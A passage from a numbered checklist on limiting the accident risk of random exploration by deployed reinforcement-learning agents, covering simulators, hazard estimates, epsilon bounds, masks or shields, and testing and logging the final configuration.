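3. If the greedy policy gets stuck, repair it. Where the agent lacks information, add the information or some memory, or train a stochastic policy and deploy it as trained.
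4. If the agent must learn from new experience, try to keep exploration in a simulator or in a few supervised copies, and retrain offline.
5. If exploration has to continue in service, force each alternative action in a simulator to find the exposed states and estimate h. Then estimate N for the whole deployment, with all copies included, and agree on a tolerable risk R.
6. Calculate R/h, the expected number of random draws that the risk limit allows in exposed states. If it is too small for the agent to learn anything, set epsilon to zero in those states or use a mask or shield. Apply any mask to the greedy choice and the update as well.
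7. Recalculate the hazard with the harmful draws that the mask or shield misses, and set epsilon no higher than R/(hN) with the new h. If accidents must never happen, accept only draws from actions known to be safe.
8. Test the exact configuration that will run, including the mask, the shield, the fallback policy and the rule for ties. Record every random or overridden action in service, and repeat the test whenever one of these settings changes.
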